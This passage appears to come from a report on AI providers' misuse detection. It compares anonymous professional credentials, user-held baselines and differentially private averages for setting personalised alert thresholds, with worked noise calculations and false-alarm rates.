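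Users could also hold the evidence themselves. A professional body could issue a digital credential certifying that its holder is a malware analyst, and some cryptographic designs let the holder prove this without revealing their name or letting the provider link one use to the next. The provider would not have to store identity documents, but it would find it harder to connect suspicious sessions, so it would need a way to revoke credentials and prevent people from lending them.

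Letting users hold their own baselines works less well. The provider could sign each user's average, store it on the user's device and delete its own copy. The analyst would present the baseline because it raises the threshold, but an accountant whose baseline lowers the threshold would be better off deleting it and appearing as a new user. Personalization would then only raise thresholds, which lowered the overall hit rate by 9 or 10 percentage points in the earlier example.

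Differential privacy protects a stored statistic by adding random noise to it. The method guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. For an average of n sessions whose scores lie within a range of width R, one standard way to achieve this adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × R / (n × ε)

Suppose the provider limits scores to between −3 and 5, so that R is 8, and sets ε to 1. For the analyst's ten sessions, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.13. The formula for the personal threshold gives the user's own average a weight of 0.86, which reduces the effect on the threshold to 0.98:

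| | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if misuse adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.39 | 0.2% | 54% |
| Noise one standard deviation low | 3.41 | 2.8% | 86% |
| Noise one standard deviation high | 5.37 | 0.006% | 19% |

Averaged over the possible noise values, the analyst's false-alarm rate is about 2.2%, which is lower than the 5.6% under the common threshold but loses much of the benefit of personalising. After 50 sessions, the noise in the threshold shrinks to 0.22 and the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.15%, close to the 0.12% without noise. But frequent updates weaken the privacy guarantee, because ten noisy averages, each released with an ε of 1, can have a combined ε of 10.

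This noise hides what happened in any one session from someone who later obtains the average, but not the analyst's overall pattern of work, which the threshold has to reflect. Hiding that pattern would require noise with a standard deviation of about 11, which is 14 times the spread between users' true averages. But noise of only 0.04 would hide any one member's entire contribution to the average of 300 malware analysts. A provider could therefore publish or share thresholds for whole occupations with strong privacy protection and almost no loss of accuracy, though it would still have to know each user's occupation.
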